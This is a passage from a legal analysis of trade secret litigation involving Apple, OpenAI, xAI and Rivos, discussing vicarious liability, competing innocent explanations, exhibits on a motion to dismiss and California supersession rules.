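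Apple itself has benefited from this policy. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a startup sued after Apple decided not to buy it and hired some of its engineers instead. A California appeals court ruled for Apple, finding that the engineers could use knowledge and skills from their old jobs. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the 400 former Apple employees on its staff. But Apple won at summary judgment, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI should win on the complaint alone.

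Section 16600 protects a person's right to work but doesn't entitle them to take their old employer's files. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* reproduces Tishler's comment on the February order that hiring from a competitor "is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". That distinction defeats a complaint that alleges only hiring, but it doesn't help a company that plausibly hired someone and also took the secrets. Apple's complaint requests orders that would require the defendants to preserve evidence, stop using Apple's information and return it, but none that would bar anyone from working at OpenAI.

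A plaintiff's motive does not decide a motion to dismiss. Even if Apple sued mainly to frighten its engineers into staying, its claim would survive if the alleged facts made misappropriation plausible. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit because it lacked necessary facts, and her reported reasoning did not depend on whether Musk was harassing OpenAI. The policy favoring employee mobility matters at this stage because it makes judges cautious about inferring theft from recruiting, as Lin was in June. Motive can matter more after the case ends, because the DTSA lets a judge award legal fees to a defendant that defeats a claim brought in bad faith.

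## When an employer answers for its employees

Apple could win against OpenAI without showing that anyone in charge there asked for a trade secret or knew that an employee had one. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their jobs. OpenAI defeated this theory in xAI's case largely because the alleged copying took place before the people involved started work at OpenAI. Liu and Tan, however, already worked there during most of the conduct Apple alleges.

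### Employment, scope and timing

Judges apply vicarious liability to trade secret claims as they do to other civil wrongs, although the DTSA does not mention it, and Judge Lin did so in *Flexport*. The plaintiff has to allege that someone misappropriated a secret while employed by the defendant and acting within the scope of the job. The employee's knowledge is enough, whatever the employer knew, so OpenAI's argument that it had no reason to suspect Li's presentation would not defeat a claim of vicarious liability.

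The scope of employment covers more than the tasks in a job description. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), the California Supreme Court held a building contractor liable after an employee threw a hammer at another company's worker, because the two had been arguing about the job. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the same court refused to hold a hospital liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient, because his motives were personal and the job had only given him the opportunity.

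The court in *Lisa M.* also noted that an employer can be liable even if the employee wasn't trying to serve it. Benefit to the employer is still useful evidence in a trade secret case because it is often the best sign that someone took information for work and not for personal reasons.

Suppose Ruiz copies Northgate's coating recipe two days before she leaves to work for Halden. Halden is not vicariously liable for the copying, because she still works for Northgate. If she follows the recipe in Halden's factory a month later, Halden is liable for that use, even if she never tells anyone where she got it. If she sells the recipe to her cousin's company one weekend, Halden probably isn't liable, even though she works there.

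A plaintiff can sometimes sue a new employer over what a recruit did before starting work by alleging that the recruit was already acting as its agent, but this is difficult without specific facts. In *Alert Enterprise*, the plaintiff alleged that its employee had "repeatedly met" with a competitor's chief executive and "conspired" with him before resigning. As OpenAI pointed out to Judge Lin, the judge in that case found the agency claim conclusory. A plaintiff can also allege ratification, which means that the employer adopted the wrong afterward, for example by learning of it and doing nothing.

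### Li, Fraiture and the February order

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI argued that it was not vicariously liable for Li because he had never been its employee. Fraiture did join OpenAI, but by xAI's own account he had deleted the code before his first day, so OpenAI argued that he could not have used it there.

That doesn't quite follow, because an engineer can delete a file and still remember how the code works. But xAI did not allege that Fraiture was using anything he remembered, and judges in California don't assume that new hires will use what they remember from their old jobs.

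Judge Lin agreed with OpenAI in February 2026. She rejected vicarious liability because the former xAI employees did not work at OpenAI when they allegedly took the secrets, and xAI had not alleged that they later used the secrets there, the Daily Journal reported. She wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets" is not misappropriation. According to Courthouse News Service, she was also concerned that if employers had to answer for what recruits did before being hired, even if nobody used the information, any company could face liability for hiring someone who had improperly taken files from an old job.

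This reasoning is persuasive because a company has little control over what a recruit does on a competitor's laptop. It also leaves the injured company with other claims. xAI could still sue the engineers, and it could have sued OpenAI for inducing the theft or knowingly accepting the code if it had facts to support those claims.

xAI's early success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. The restraining order barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its information, and OpenAI then withdrew his offer. Tishler points out that this also kept xAI from arguing that OpenAI had put his alleged theft to use. It's hard to fault xAI for that choice, because letting Li take its source code to a competitor in order to build a better lawsuit would have made little sense.

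The attempt to open xAI's data center document met the timing requirement because the employee had already started at OpenAI. But the attempt failed, so there was no misappropriation for OpenAI to answer for.

### *Apple v. Rivos*

OpenAI supported its point about Li by citing a decision Judge Davila had made against Apple, *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, August 11, 2023).

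Rivos, a startup that began in May 2021, hired nearly 50 people from Apple. Both companies designed systems-on-a-chip, which combine components such as a computer's processor, graphics and memory on a single chip. Apple used the Arm architecture, while Rivos used an open-source alternative called RISC-V and said its chips were for data centers and servers. Apple sued Rivos and several engineers in April 2022, and six of the engineers were still defendants when Judge Davila ruled. By then Apple had filed its third complaint and obtained some discovery.

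Judge Davila first held that Apple had identified its trade secrets. The complaint listed broad categories, such as chip designs and source code, but Apple also relied on a sealed declaration in which one of its vice presidents explained what was secret about particular specifications. Rivos replied that chip experts "undoubtedly" knew much of this already, but the judge dismissed that as speculation.

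The outcome for each engineer depended mostly on how he came to have Apple's files.

| Engineer | What Apple alleged | DTSA claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky Wen | Moved 390 gigabytes, about half of it personal photos and videos, to his own drive after accepting Rivos's offer | Survived | Survived |
| Jim Hardage | Moved 37 gigabytes to external drives in the days before he resigned | Survived | Survived |
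| Prabhu Rajamani | Copied chip design files to external drives until his last day | Survived | Survived |
| Laurent Pinot | Kept weekly laptop backups that began before Rivos approached him | Dismissed | Survived |
| Weidong Ye | Still had source code in his iCloud drive, saved at an unstated time | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Kai Wang | Still had synced Apple files in his iCloud drive | Not brought | Survived |

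Judge Davila found it reasonable to infer that Wen, Hardage and Rajamani had used Apple's secrets at Rivos or might do so, because they had taken a great deal of confidential data just before leaving and had gone on to similar work. Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that it would be "unreasonable" to make a plaintiff show, before discovery, exactly how defendants had used its secrets. He would not draw the same inference about Pinot and Ye, who had only kept access to files.

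This context changes the meaning of the "mere possession" passage that OpenAI quoted against xAI. Judge Davila was writing about Pinot's "regular weekly backups." OpenAI replaced those words with "former employer's information" in brackets, which makes the sentence sound like a rule about anyone who has an old employer's files. Davila accepted the general rule that possession alone isn't misappropriation, but he inferred more than possession from suspicious copying. The edit made little difference in xAI's case, because OpenAI used the quotation to defend people who were not accused of taking anything, but it would be misleading in a defense of Liu.

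Judge Davila dismissed the DTSA claim against Rivos itself. Apple had initially alleged that Rivos used or disclosed the secrets, but when it opposed the motion to dismiss, it appeared to abandon that theory and argued only that Rivos had acquired them through the engineers. The judge rejected that argument because the engineers did not yet work for Rivos when they allegedly took the files. The judge also found that Rivos had not induced them to do so. Apple's own complaint alleged that Rivos's chief executive had told recruits not to keep confidential information, and advising them on what to say to their Apple managers did not amount to inducement.

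Apple's ratification argument also failed. Apple said Rivos had learned that its employees held Apple documents and had then interfered with Apple's attempts to get them back. Judge Davila held that a company can't ratify wrongs that people committed before they became its employees. He added that Apple itself had described Rivos as investigating the matter and cooperating to some degree.

One part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the rest. If three engineers were plausibly using Apple's secrets in their jobs at Rivos, Rivos should have been responsible under ordinary vicarious liability. The most likely explanation is that Apple had stopped arguing that Rivos was liable for use of the secrets. The decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a company can escape liability when its employees use stolen files at work.

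Apple had 21 days to file a corrected complaint. Fortune (2023) reported that Rivos countersued in September 2023, objecting that Apple let employees store work documents in their iCloud and iMessage accounts but didn't inspect those accounts when they left. OpenAI now makes a similar argument. Apple and the six engineers later dropped their claims against each other, and the engineers agreed not to access, use or disclose Apple's trade secrets, according to Proskauer. A stay in January 2024 gave Apple and Rivos time to discuss a settlement. They settled early that year, and Apple obtained a forensic inspection of Rivos's systems, according to *OpenAI Turns Apple's iCloud Policy Into Trade Secrets Defense* (2026), a TechTimes article.

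### Liu's downloads

In its DTSA claim against OpenAI, Apple describes its former employees' acts as OpenAI's own and does not mention vicarious liability. That omission shouldn't defeat the claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. City of Shelby* (2014) that a judge should not dismiss a complaint for stating its legal theory imperfectly. Apple still has to allege the facts that vicarious liability requires.

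Apple tries to tie Liu's conduct to OpenAI by repeatedly stating that Liu acted "while employed by OpenAI" or while working there. In *Rivos*, Judge Davila had noted that Apple did not allege that the engineers improperly acquired secrets "while at Rivos." Apple may well have written its new complaint with that sentence in mind.

Liu's downloads allegedly began more than two weeks after he left for OpenAI, so their timing supports holding OpenAI vicariously liable. The case is weaker for the laptop he failed to return when he left Apple. He may not have started at OpenAI by then, and Judge Davila found merely keeping something insufficient in Pinot's case. The employees who emailed themselves Apple files "around the time they are leaving" present the same difficulty as Li and Fraiture. Peng was still working for Apple when she sent Liu her updates, so OpenAI isn't vicariously liable for her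 sending them, though it might be for his receiving them.

Apple has a harder time showing that Liu acted within the scope of his employment. Liu was developing hardware for OpenAI and allegedly downloaded material about making and testing hardware, which suggests a connection with his work. But Apple does not allege that he used an OpenAI computer, that the files helped with a task his manager had given him, or that he saved them on OpenAI's systems. He allegedly used Apple laptops and joked with a friend about his access.

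Some of the downloads were apparently meant to help Peng prepare for her interview. Giving a candidate the answers in advance doesn't normally help the company interviewing her, but it would help OpenAI if, as Apple alleges, the interviews were a way to extract secrets. Apple also says Liu was "recruiting" Peng, which would help Apple's case if recruiting was part of his job and not just a favor to a friend.

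Apple should probably survive a motion to dismiss on this point, because whether an employee acted within the scope of his job usually depends on facts that come out later. *Rivos* also gives Judge Davila a basis for inferring that Liu used the files. Wen and Hardage took far more data than the dozens of files Liu allegedly downloaded, but they took it before changing jobs. Liu allegedly looked for Apple's information when his job was already to develop OpenAI's hardware. If he used it for that work, OpenAI would be responsible even if his manager didn't know.

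### Tan's position

Interviewing hardware engineers is part of a chief hardware officer's job, so OpenAI can't easily argue that Tan acted outside the scope of his employment if he asked them for a competitor's secrets. The dispute about Tan is mainly over whether he obtained any secrets.

Tan allegedly emailed himself information about suppliers while he still worked for Apple, so neither OpenAI nor io was his employer then. He then went to work for io. Apple doesn't date most of the interviews it describes. If any took place before OpenAI acquired io, io would be the employer responsible for them, unless Apple can show that the two companies were really one business.

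Apple also alleges that Tan "retained or obtained" the exit checklist while employed at OpenAI. Under *Rivos*, keeping a document he had received lawfully would not be misappropriation. If he and his colleagues passed it to recruits, they would have disclosed it as OpenAI employees, though Apple would still have to show that the checklist was a trade secret.

### The August 2026 motion and Apple's answer

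OpenAI mainly denies that its employees did anything wrong. If neither Liu nor Tan misappropriated a secret, OpenAI has nothing to be vicariously liable for. It can't tell Judge Davila that Liu never joined the company or that he deleted everything before he arrived.

In its August 2026 motion, OpenAI described former Apple employees as "not aware of their latent access" to Apple's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026). That description resembles the situation of Pinot and Ye, who still had access to Apple files through arrangements made before they left. It doesn't fit Apple's account of Liu, who allegedly knew about his access and used it for weeks.

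Claims Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI also wrote that many of the former employees were "trying to help Apple, at Apple's request". If that were true of Liu's downloads, it would undermine vicarious liability in another way, because he would have been helping Apple rather than working for OpenAI. Apple denies that anyone there approved the downloads.

According to TechTimes, OpenAI also argues in its motion that even if Liu or Tan did something improper, Apple has not adequately alleged that OpenAI directed or ratified it. The article doesn't quote the passage, but the description fits OpenAI's August 26 reply, in which, 9to5Mac reported, OpenAI objected that Apple turns one person's conduct into "acquisition or use by another". Such an argument would be incomplete, because an employer can also be liable for a wrong it neither directed nor ratified if the employee was acting within the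 scope of the job.

OpenAI says Tan has always told his team that it "must not use" other companies' confidential information. Such an instruction would be good evidence that the company didn't encourage theft. But it would not necessarily defeat vicarious liability, just as a delivery company can be responsible for a speeding driver even if it has a rule against speeding. The similar instruction in *Rivos* counted in the startup's favor partly because Apple had put it in the complaint, and Apple has not acknowledged any such instruction at OpenAI.

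Apple's August 19 opposition defends its claims against the two men but also relies on OpenAI's "own independent conduct", according to 9to5Mac. Apple could therefore keep OpenAI in the case even if Judge Davila decides that Liu acted for himself. The most obvious examples of that conduct are the instructions to candidates and the metal-finishing work, neither of which depends on Liu.

Apple's broader statement that OpenAI was "the beneficiary of every act" adds less to its case. In the October 2025 motion, OpenAI cited *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), in which a judge observed that employees could have taken secrets without their new employer's knowledge, even if the employer eventually benefited. Benefit to the company can help show that an employee acted within the scope of the job, but it doesn't show that the company directed a theft or that the thief already worked there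 when it happened.

### How *Rivos* applies to OpenAI

The TechTimes article calls *Rivos* the "closest structural precedent" to Apple's suit against OpenAI, but press accounts of the motion, opposition and reply do not say whether either side cites it. Both sides have reason to cite it, because Apple was also the plaintiff in that case and the same judge decided it.

OpenAI can use the decision to show that Judge Davila treats a company separately from its employees. He dismissed the DTSA claim against Rivos but allowed it against three of the engineers, even though, according to the order, Rivos acknowledged that some former Apple employees' folders had automatically synced to Rivos devices. OpenAI can also compare its alleged advice on leaving Apple with the advice Rivos gave its recruits, though Rivos wasn't accused of handing out a confidential Apple document.

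The decision also limits what Apple can rely on now. Before Judge Davila ruled, Apple told him that Pinot had admitted in a deposition to keeping certain documents as references and reviewing them at Rivos. The admission was much better evidence than anything in the complaint, but the judge refused to consider it because the complaint didn't include it. The same rule keeps out Apple's later claims about 11 more employees unless Apple amends its complaint. The amended complaint would have to say what each of them did because, under *Rivos*, keeping files is different from using them.

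The most important difference from *Rivos* favors Apple. Judge Davila rejected the claim against Rivos largely because its engineers had taken the files before they worked there, whereas Apple now accuses two current OpenAI employees of misconduct on the job. Apple also alleges conduct by the company itself, which was missing in *Rivos*. Apple would be wise to keep its claim of use this time, because Liu's alleged use of the files at work would give it a simple case for vicarious liability.

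OpenAI also argues that Apple's allegations of harm are largely boilerplate and that its months of delay before suing undercut its claim of ongoing harm, according to iClarified. *Rivos* helps Apple here, because Judge Davila held in that case in 2023 that harm is generally presumed once a plaintiff has adequately alleged misappropriation. *Rivos* is less helpful than it first appears on whether Apple has identified its trade secrets, because Apple's DTSA claims against OpenAI don't rely on a sealed declaration like the one that persuaded him then.

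OpenAI wants a dismissal with prejudice, but in Apple's suit against Rivos, Judge Davila let Apple amend its complaint again even though Apple had already filed three. Apple had told him it had more facts to allege.

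## Innocent explanations and evidence from outside the complaint

OpenAI offered both judges innocent explanations for conduct that the plaintiffs found suspicious. Such an explanation can defeat a complaint only if it makes the plaintiff's account implausible. In its October 2025 motion against xAI, OpenAI relied mostly on the wording of xAI's complaint. Against Apple, it also submitted text messages and other documents, and the companies disagree about whether Judge Davila may consider them yet.

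### When two explanations compete

The basic rule favors plaintiffs by letting a complaint survive when both sides offer plausible explanations. A judge may dismiss it only if the defendant's explanation is so convincing that the plaintiff's is implausible. The rule comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Starr v. County of Los Angeles* (2011), usually cited as *Starr v. Baca*. Dion Starr, a jail inmate, sued Sheriff Leroy Baca, alleging that deputies had let other inmates stab him. The innocent explanation was that Baca hadn't known what his deputies were doing, but the court let the suit continue.

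The limit comes from the Ninth Circuit's *In re Century Aluminum Co. Securities Litigation* (2013). Shareholders sued over a stock offering and could win only if their shares came from it. They had bought on the open market, where many older shares were also trading, and they alleged nothing to show which kind they had. The court ruled against them, holding that facts "merely consistent with" the plaintiff's explanation are not enough if they also fit the innocent one. The plaintiff needs something more, such as facts "tending to exclude" the innocent explanation.

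These decisions seem to conflict, and the Ninth Circuit amended *Century Aluminum* in April 2013 to reconcile them. It explained that Starr had alleged facts tending to exclude the possibility that the sheriff was ignorant, while the shareholders had offered nothing similar. A plaintiff doesn't have to rule out the innocent explanation, because that would amount to proving the case. But at least some of the alleged facts should fit the plaintiff's explanation better than the innocent one.

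Suppose Northgate alleges only that Halden's batteries improved after Ruiz arrived, and Halden replies that it bought better ovens. The improvement fits either explanation, so Northgate loses. If Northgate adds that Ruiz reset the ovens to the exact temperature in Northgate's secret recipe, the complaint should survive, even though Halden's engineers might have found that temperature themselves.

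Judges disagree about how far a plaintiff must rule out innocent explanations. In *Waln v. Dysart School District*, a student said her school district had enforced its graduation dress code against her religious dress but not against a classmate whose cap carried a secular message. The Ninth Circuit (2022) let her claims proceed. Judge Baker dissented on that point because nothing she alleged tended to exclude the possibility that the classmate "simply broke the rules". The court was stricter in another case, reproduced on FindLaw, in which a woman named Rueda Vidal said officers had arrested her without cause. The officers said they already knew her immigration status, and the court found that she hadn't alleged enough to overcome that explanation.

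### The explanations OpenAI gave in xAI's case

OpenAI's best innocent explanation in October 2025 was that the link its recruiter sent Li led to ordinary hiring paperwork. OpenAI cited *CleanFish v. Sims* (2020), in which a company accused a supplier of working with the company's former employee to take trade secrets. The supplier had been in constant contact with the employee before he left, but the judge found this consistent with "an innocent explanation".

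This is a sound use of the rule. Recruiters routinely send candidates paperwork, and xAI alleged nothing about the link that fit theft better than hiring. OpenAI cited *Twombly* and *Iqbal* rather than *Starr* or *Century Aluminum*, but *Century Aluminum* would have supported its argument.

OpenAI made a similar argument about pay. xAI had suggested that the generous offers to Li and Fraiture were partly a reward for stealing. OpenAI answered that AI researchers are expensive, and that xAI itself admitted spending "immense" sums on them and had offered both men millions. That explanation is convincing, but OpenAI asked too much when it said xAI needed to allege that the offers exceeded what the two engineers were worth without stolen secrets. An employer could pay the market rate and still make the job depend on bringing the code.

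OpenAI claimed that discovery would show "unequivocally" that Li's interview presentation never happened. Unlike an innocent explanation, this claim denies the alleged event. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to disregard such a denial. It belongs in OpenAI's answer, which Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) described as containing a summary of the defense.

### "At least equally plausible"

In the August 2026 motion, OpenAI called its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. According to MacRumors, Apple replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent a case proceeds when both sides offer plausible explanations. Cult of Mac's *Apple urges judge not to dismiss its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Apple treated the phrase as a concession that should be enough to prevent dismissal.

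Apple reads too much into OpenAI's phrase. "At least" allows for the possibility that OpenAI's explanation is the better one, and OpenAI could say it meant only that the facts are ambiguous. But the phrase was unwise in this court. In a March 2018 decision excerpted by vLex, another judge in the same district cited *Starr* and held that an "equally plausible interpretation in Plaintiffs' favor" was enough to survive. OpenAI used a better phrase against xAI, "more likely explanations", which it borrowed from *Iqbal*.

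OpenAI's innocent explanation shouldn't decide the motion either way, because its weight depends on which of Tan's acts it covers. OpenAI says he kept Apple's exit checklist so that new hires would follow Apple's security procedures. That is possible, since someone who knows the procedures is more likely to return a laptop properly. But OpenAI's alleged advice on leaving Apple without attracting attention seems more like help with evading those procedures than with following them. The explanation also doesn't account for Tan's alleged questions about unannounced products.

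OpenAI gives two explanations for Liu's downloads. Cult of Mac reported that OpenAI suggested they could have come from device syncing he didn't know about. In its August 26 reply, OpenAI argued that he made them at the direction of Apple employees and for Apple's benefit, according to iClarified. Defendants may argue in the alternative, and each explanation could be true of different files. But they can't both explain the same download, because a person who downloads a file at a colleague's request knows that he is downloading it. Neither explanation fits Apple's allegation, which Judge Davila has to accept for now, that Liu discovered a login bug, joked about it and spent weeks taking files.

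### Which documents a judge may consider

A motion to dismiss tests the complaint, so judges normally ignore other evidence. Under Rule 12(d), a judge who relies on outside evidence must treat the motion as one for summary judgment and give both sides a chance to present their own evidence. Otherwise a defendant could win with documents from its own files before the plaintiff could use discovery to answer them.

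There are two main exceptions. Incorporation by reference lets a judge read a document that the plaintiff didn't attach if the complaint quotes it extensively or the claim depends on it. This stops a plaintiff from quoting one clause of a contract and leaving out another that defeats the claim. Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as the date of a court filing.

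The Ninth Circuit warned against stretching both exceptions in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018). A shareholder had accused Orexigen, a drug company, of misleading investors about a weight-loss drug, and the trial judge dismissed the case after considering many documents the company supplied. The Ninth Circuit reversed in part and described a "concerning pattern" of defendants using outside documents to defeat otherwise adequate complaints. The court held that even when a complaint incorporates a document, a judge may not assume its contents are true merely to contradict well-pleaded facts. Judicial notice has a similar limit, because a judge can recognize that a document exists without accepting everything in it.

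### OpenAI's exhibits

OpenAI included text messages, a website listing Apple's code names and its own interview guide with its motion. It did so because, it said, Apple had built its complaint on "selectively excerpted communications and ordinary conduct stripped of context", according to Claims Journal. Apple objected that a judge must decide the motion from the complaint alone. Apple is right about most of this material, though its objection leaves out the two exceptions to that rule.

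Apple's complaint quotes Liu's messages to Peng but not the messages in which other Apple colleagues asked him for help, and Apple's claim doesn't depend on those. Under *Khoja*, a document that merely supports a defense is not part of the complaint. Courts can't take judicial notice of private text messages either, since people can reasonably dispute what they mean.

OpenAI has a better argument that the court should read the rest of any conversation Apple did quote. If Tan's message about "show and tell" specified "shipped" parts, Judge Davila could consider the whole message, because incorporation by reference is meant to prevent such selective quotation. The same reasoning could apply to Liu's message about his access to Apple's network storage. iClarified reported that, according to OpenAI, he sent it to an Apple employee after a colleague asked for help finding documents. But Peng was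 an Apple employee until April, so OpenAI's description could be accurate even if Apple is right about what Liu was doing.

The website is the exhibit most likely to qualify for judicial notice. Judges sometimes use a web page to establish what was public at a particular time, without assuming that the page is accurate. OpenAI is probably citing it to suggest that knowing a code name doesn't reveal inside knowledge if anyone can look it up. That argument works only if the name Tan allegedly used was on the page before the interview. Even then, it would help OpenAI only a little, because Tan allegedly asked about Apple's plan for the product, which a public code name wouldn't reveal.

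Judge Davila could consider the interview guide if it is the source of the OpenAI instructions to candidates that Apple quotes, but not if it is an internal document for interviewers, because Apple didn't rely on such a document. OpenAI presumably wants to use the guide to support its claim that Tan followed normal recruiting practice, but a written guide can't establish what he asked candidates.

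Judge Davila held Apple to its own complaint in *Rivos*, so he would be consistent if he now excluded most of OpenAI's exhibits.

### Liu's messages with his Apple colleagues

OpenAI published Liu's messages on August 3, with names and Apple information blacked out. They run from January 22, his last day at Apple, to March 5. Most are between Liu and one colleague, apparently his former manager:

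- January 22–23: The colleague copied files that Liu was leaving behind, using AirDrop. Liu suggested also copying the other files in his "apple iCloud folder".
- January 27: Liu said the colleague could stay signed in to his iCloud account to finish copying, but suggested signing out of iMessage because material from his "new company" might appear there. The colleague also asked about a shipping plan, and Liu answered.
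- January 30–31: Liu noticed that a folder had gone from his iCloud. The colleague then signed out of the account and said he had declined to keep a copy of its contents.
- February 14: The colleague asked Liu to refresh his memory of an Apple matter and to suggest an engineer who knew about it.
- March 5: The colleague asked about a power component. Liu suggested looking in the team's shared folder and named people to contact. Someone on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

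The messages support part of OpenAI's version of events. Apple employees kept asking Liu for help after he left, and at least one had access to his iCloud account. Liu was cooperative and openly discussed working somewhere else. Accidental syncing is also more believable because his iCloud account was mixed with Apple's files.

But nobody in the published messages asks Liu to log in to Apple's network storage or download a file for them. He mostly answers from memory. In March, for example, he says there "should be" a particular item in the shared folder, which suggests he wasn't looking at it. There are also no published messages between January 31 and February 14. Apple says Liu discovered the login bug around February 9, so no published request explains why he was using Apple's storage then.

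Apple responded that a "manager's transition question is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository", according to 9to5Mac. It added that the messages offer an innocent explanation for conduct it never complained about. Apple is right about that, because Liu could have helped his old team in good faith and also taken files for his own use.

### The February letter and emails

OpenAI published a second set of documents to dispute Apple's claim that it had ignored a warning in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims*, described the post as a public rather than a legal response. The emails show confusion caused mainly by Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross.

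Gross sent the warning to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, at 5:53 p.m. on February 23. Thirteen minutes later, he emailed Chang again to thank him for a phone call they had never had. Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening, accusing Gross of lying and asking whether he really represented Apple. Gross explained the next day that he had meant the second email for a former Apple employee named Wang, who had called him and offered to cooperate. An in-house lawyer at Apple confirmed on February 25 that Gross's firm represented Apple and invited Chang to send the firm any further questions.

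Both companies overstate their positions. Chang did reply to Apple, but about the phone call, not the employees. OpenAI says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues", which sounds as if Apple had promised to handle the matter. In the email, Gross was describing Wang's offer to cooperate "in resolving any issues", and he did not say that Apple's concerns about OpenAI were over.

OpenAI's stronger point is that Apple never followed up before suing. The only letter in OpenAI's list of attachments is addressed to Wang, so it's unclear how much Gross told Chang about anyone else. But the DTSA doesn't require a company to warn a competitor before suing it, so a mishandled warning is no reason to dismiss the case.

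### OpenAI's denials

In the August 2026 motion, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company needed Apple's secrets and said it did want to hire the best engineers and other creative people, many of whom had chosen to leave Apple, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks US judge to dismiss Apple's trade secrets case* (2026). OpenAI went further in its public statement, saying it does "not have, nor want" any of Apple's trade secrets.

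Judge Davila can't credit these factual denials over Apple's allegations at this stage. Even if he believed OpenAI didn't need the secrets, Apple's claim could survive, because knowingly acquiring a secret is enough under the DTSA.

A device could be "entirely new" and still be built with old methods. Even if OpenAI's device looks nothing like an iPhone, it will probably need a battery, a circuit board and a case. Apple claims trade secrets in how to make and test such parts, and its metal-finishing process could be as useful on a new kind of device as on a phone.

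OpenAI's claim that it doesn't have the secrets is in tension with its argument that Apple hasn't said what they are, because a company can't easily confirm that it lacks information nobody has identified. The denial would matter more if OpenAI proved it, but that would take sworn testimony and a search of its own systems, and a court doesn't consider such evidence on a motion to dismiss.

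## Claims under state law and employment agreements

xAI's original complaint included two California claims alongside its DTSA claim, and OpenAI argued that state trade secrets law barred both state claims. OpenAI can't make that argument against Apple, whose only state-law claims are for breach of contract. Instead, it has mainly argued that those claims don't belong in federal court if the trade secret claims fail.

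### How supersession works

CUTSA, California's trade secrets statute, displaces other state-law claims based on the same taking of secrets. Lawyers call this supersession, or sometimes preemption. Section 3426.7(b) of the Civil Code exempts criminal penalties, civil claims that aren't based on misappropriation, and "contractual remedies, whether or not based upon misappropriation of a trade secret".

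CUTSA displaces a claim that depends on the same "nucleus of facts" as the alleged misappropriation. To apply this test, judges set aside the facts about trade secrets and see whether a valid claim remains. Suppose Northgate accuses Halden of unfair competition for hiring Ruiz to get the coating recipe. Without the recipe, the claim is only that Halden offered an engineer a better salary, so CUTSA displaces it. If Halden also falsely told Northgate's customers that Northgate's batteries catch fire, Northgate could sue over that lie because the claim wouldn't depend on the recipe.

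CUTSA has this effect even when the plaintiff hasn't sued under it. OpenAI made this point in the October 2025 motion, citing *Tri Tool v. Hales* (2023), because xAI had not brought a CUTSA claim. Without this rule, a plaintiff could avoid CUTSA's limits by giving a trade secret claim another name. CUTSA couldn't supersede xAI's DTSA claim, though, because a state statute can't displace a federal claim.

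Supersession can also apply to information that turns out not to be a trade secret. In *Silvaco v. Intel*, a California appeals court reasoned that a plaintiff can't use another tort to protect information that trade secrets law leaves unprotected, unless some other law makes that information the plaintiff's property. Many federal judges in California have followed that reasoning, though some have let plaintiffs pursue claims over confidential information that isn't a trade secret.

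### xAI's interference claim

xAI accused OpenAI of intentionally interfering with its prospective economic advantage, meaning business relationships from which it expected to benefit. Hiring someone's employees is not enough for such a claim. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a company that loses at-will employees, who are free to quit at any time, must show that the competitor also did something independently wrongful. The defendants in that case, two lawyers who had left an immigration firm and hired some of its staff, had also destroyed the firm's computer files, and the court upheld the judgment against them.

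xAI therefore needed a wrongful act, and the only one it pleaded was that OpenAI had violated the DTSA through "targeted poaching of xAI Confidential Information and trade secrets". That left it with no good option. With the alleged theft, CUTSA displaced the claim, and without it xAI was complaining about lawful hiring. OpenAI cited *Albert's Organics v. Holzman* (2020), in which a judge in the same district had rejected an interference claim for this reason.

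OpenAI also noted that xAI had incorporated all its trade secret allegations into the interference claim by reference. That is a weaker point, because lawyers routinely begin each claim by incorporating everything before it. xAI dropped the interference claim when it amended its complaint in October 2025. The amended complaint that Judge Lin dismissed in February 2026 contained only the DTSA claim and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Mealey's.

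### The unfair competition claim and the February order

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates another law. In its original complaint, xAI relied only on the "unlawful" part of the statute, alleging that OpenAI had violated the DTSA. OpenAI replied that this claim merely repeated the trade secret claim.

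xAI then added a theory that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair". Between competitors, that generally means conduct that violates the policy of the antitrust laws or otherwise significantly threatens competition, a standard the California Supreme Court set in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). xAI argued that OpenAI had harmed competition by poaching its employees as well as by taking its secrets. If the poaching was harmful in itself, the claim might survive without the secrets.

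On January 30, Judge Lin gave the parties her tentative view that CUTSA barred both versions of the claim. xAI had described the poaching only as a way to get its secrets and had given no other reason why hiring those employees was anticompetitive.

Such a reason is possible but rare. In *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), the Ninth Circuit described "predatory hiring" as acquiring talent to deny it to a competitor rather than to use it. xAI alleged nearly the opposite, that OpenAI wanted these people for what they knew.

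The Daily Journal gave a slightly different reason for the final ruling in February. It reported that Judge Lin rejected the unfair competition claim because the claim relied on misappropriation allegations that xAI had not sufficiently shown. A plaintiff can fix that problem by alleging better facts about the theft, but those facts don't help against supersession because they tie the claim even more closely to trade secrets. The difference didn't affect the outcome, since xAI never supplied the missing facts.

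xAI lost little by losing this claim. The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions and restitution but not damages, and the DTSA already offered both an injunction and damages.

### The request to strike five names

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to strike two paragraphs from xAI's complaint if she let any claim proceed. Those paragraphs were about five former xAI employees whom xAI named but accused of nothing beyond taking jobs at OpenAI. Rule 12(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge remove "immaterial" or "scandalous" matter from a complaint. The request did not cover Li, Fraiture or the finance executive.

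OpenAI gave four reasons:

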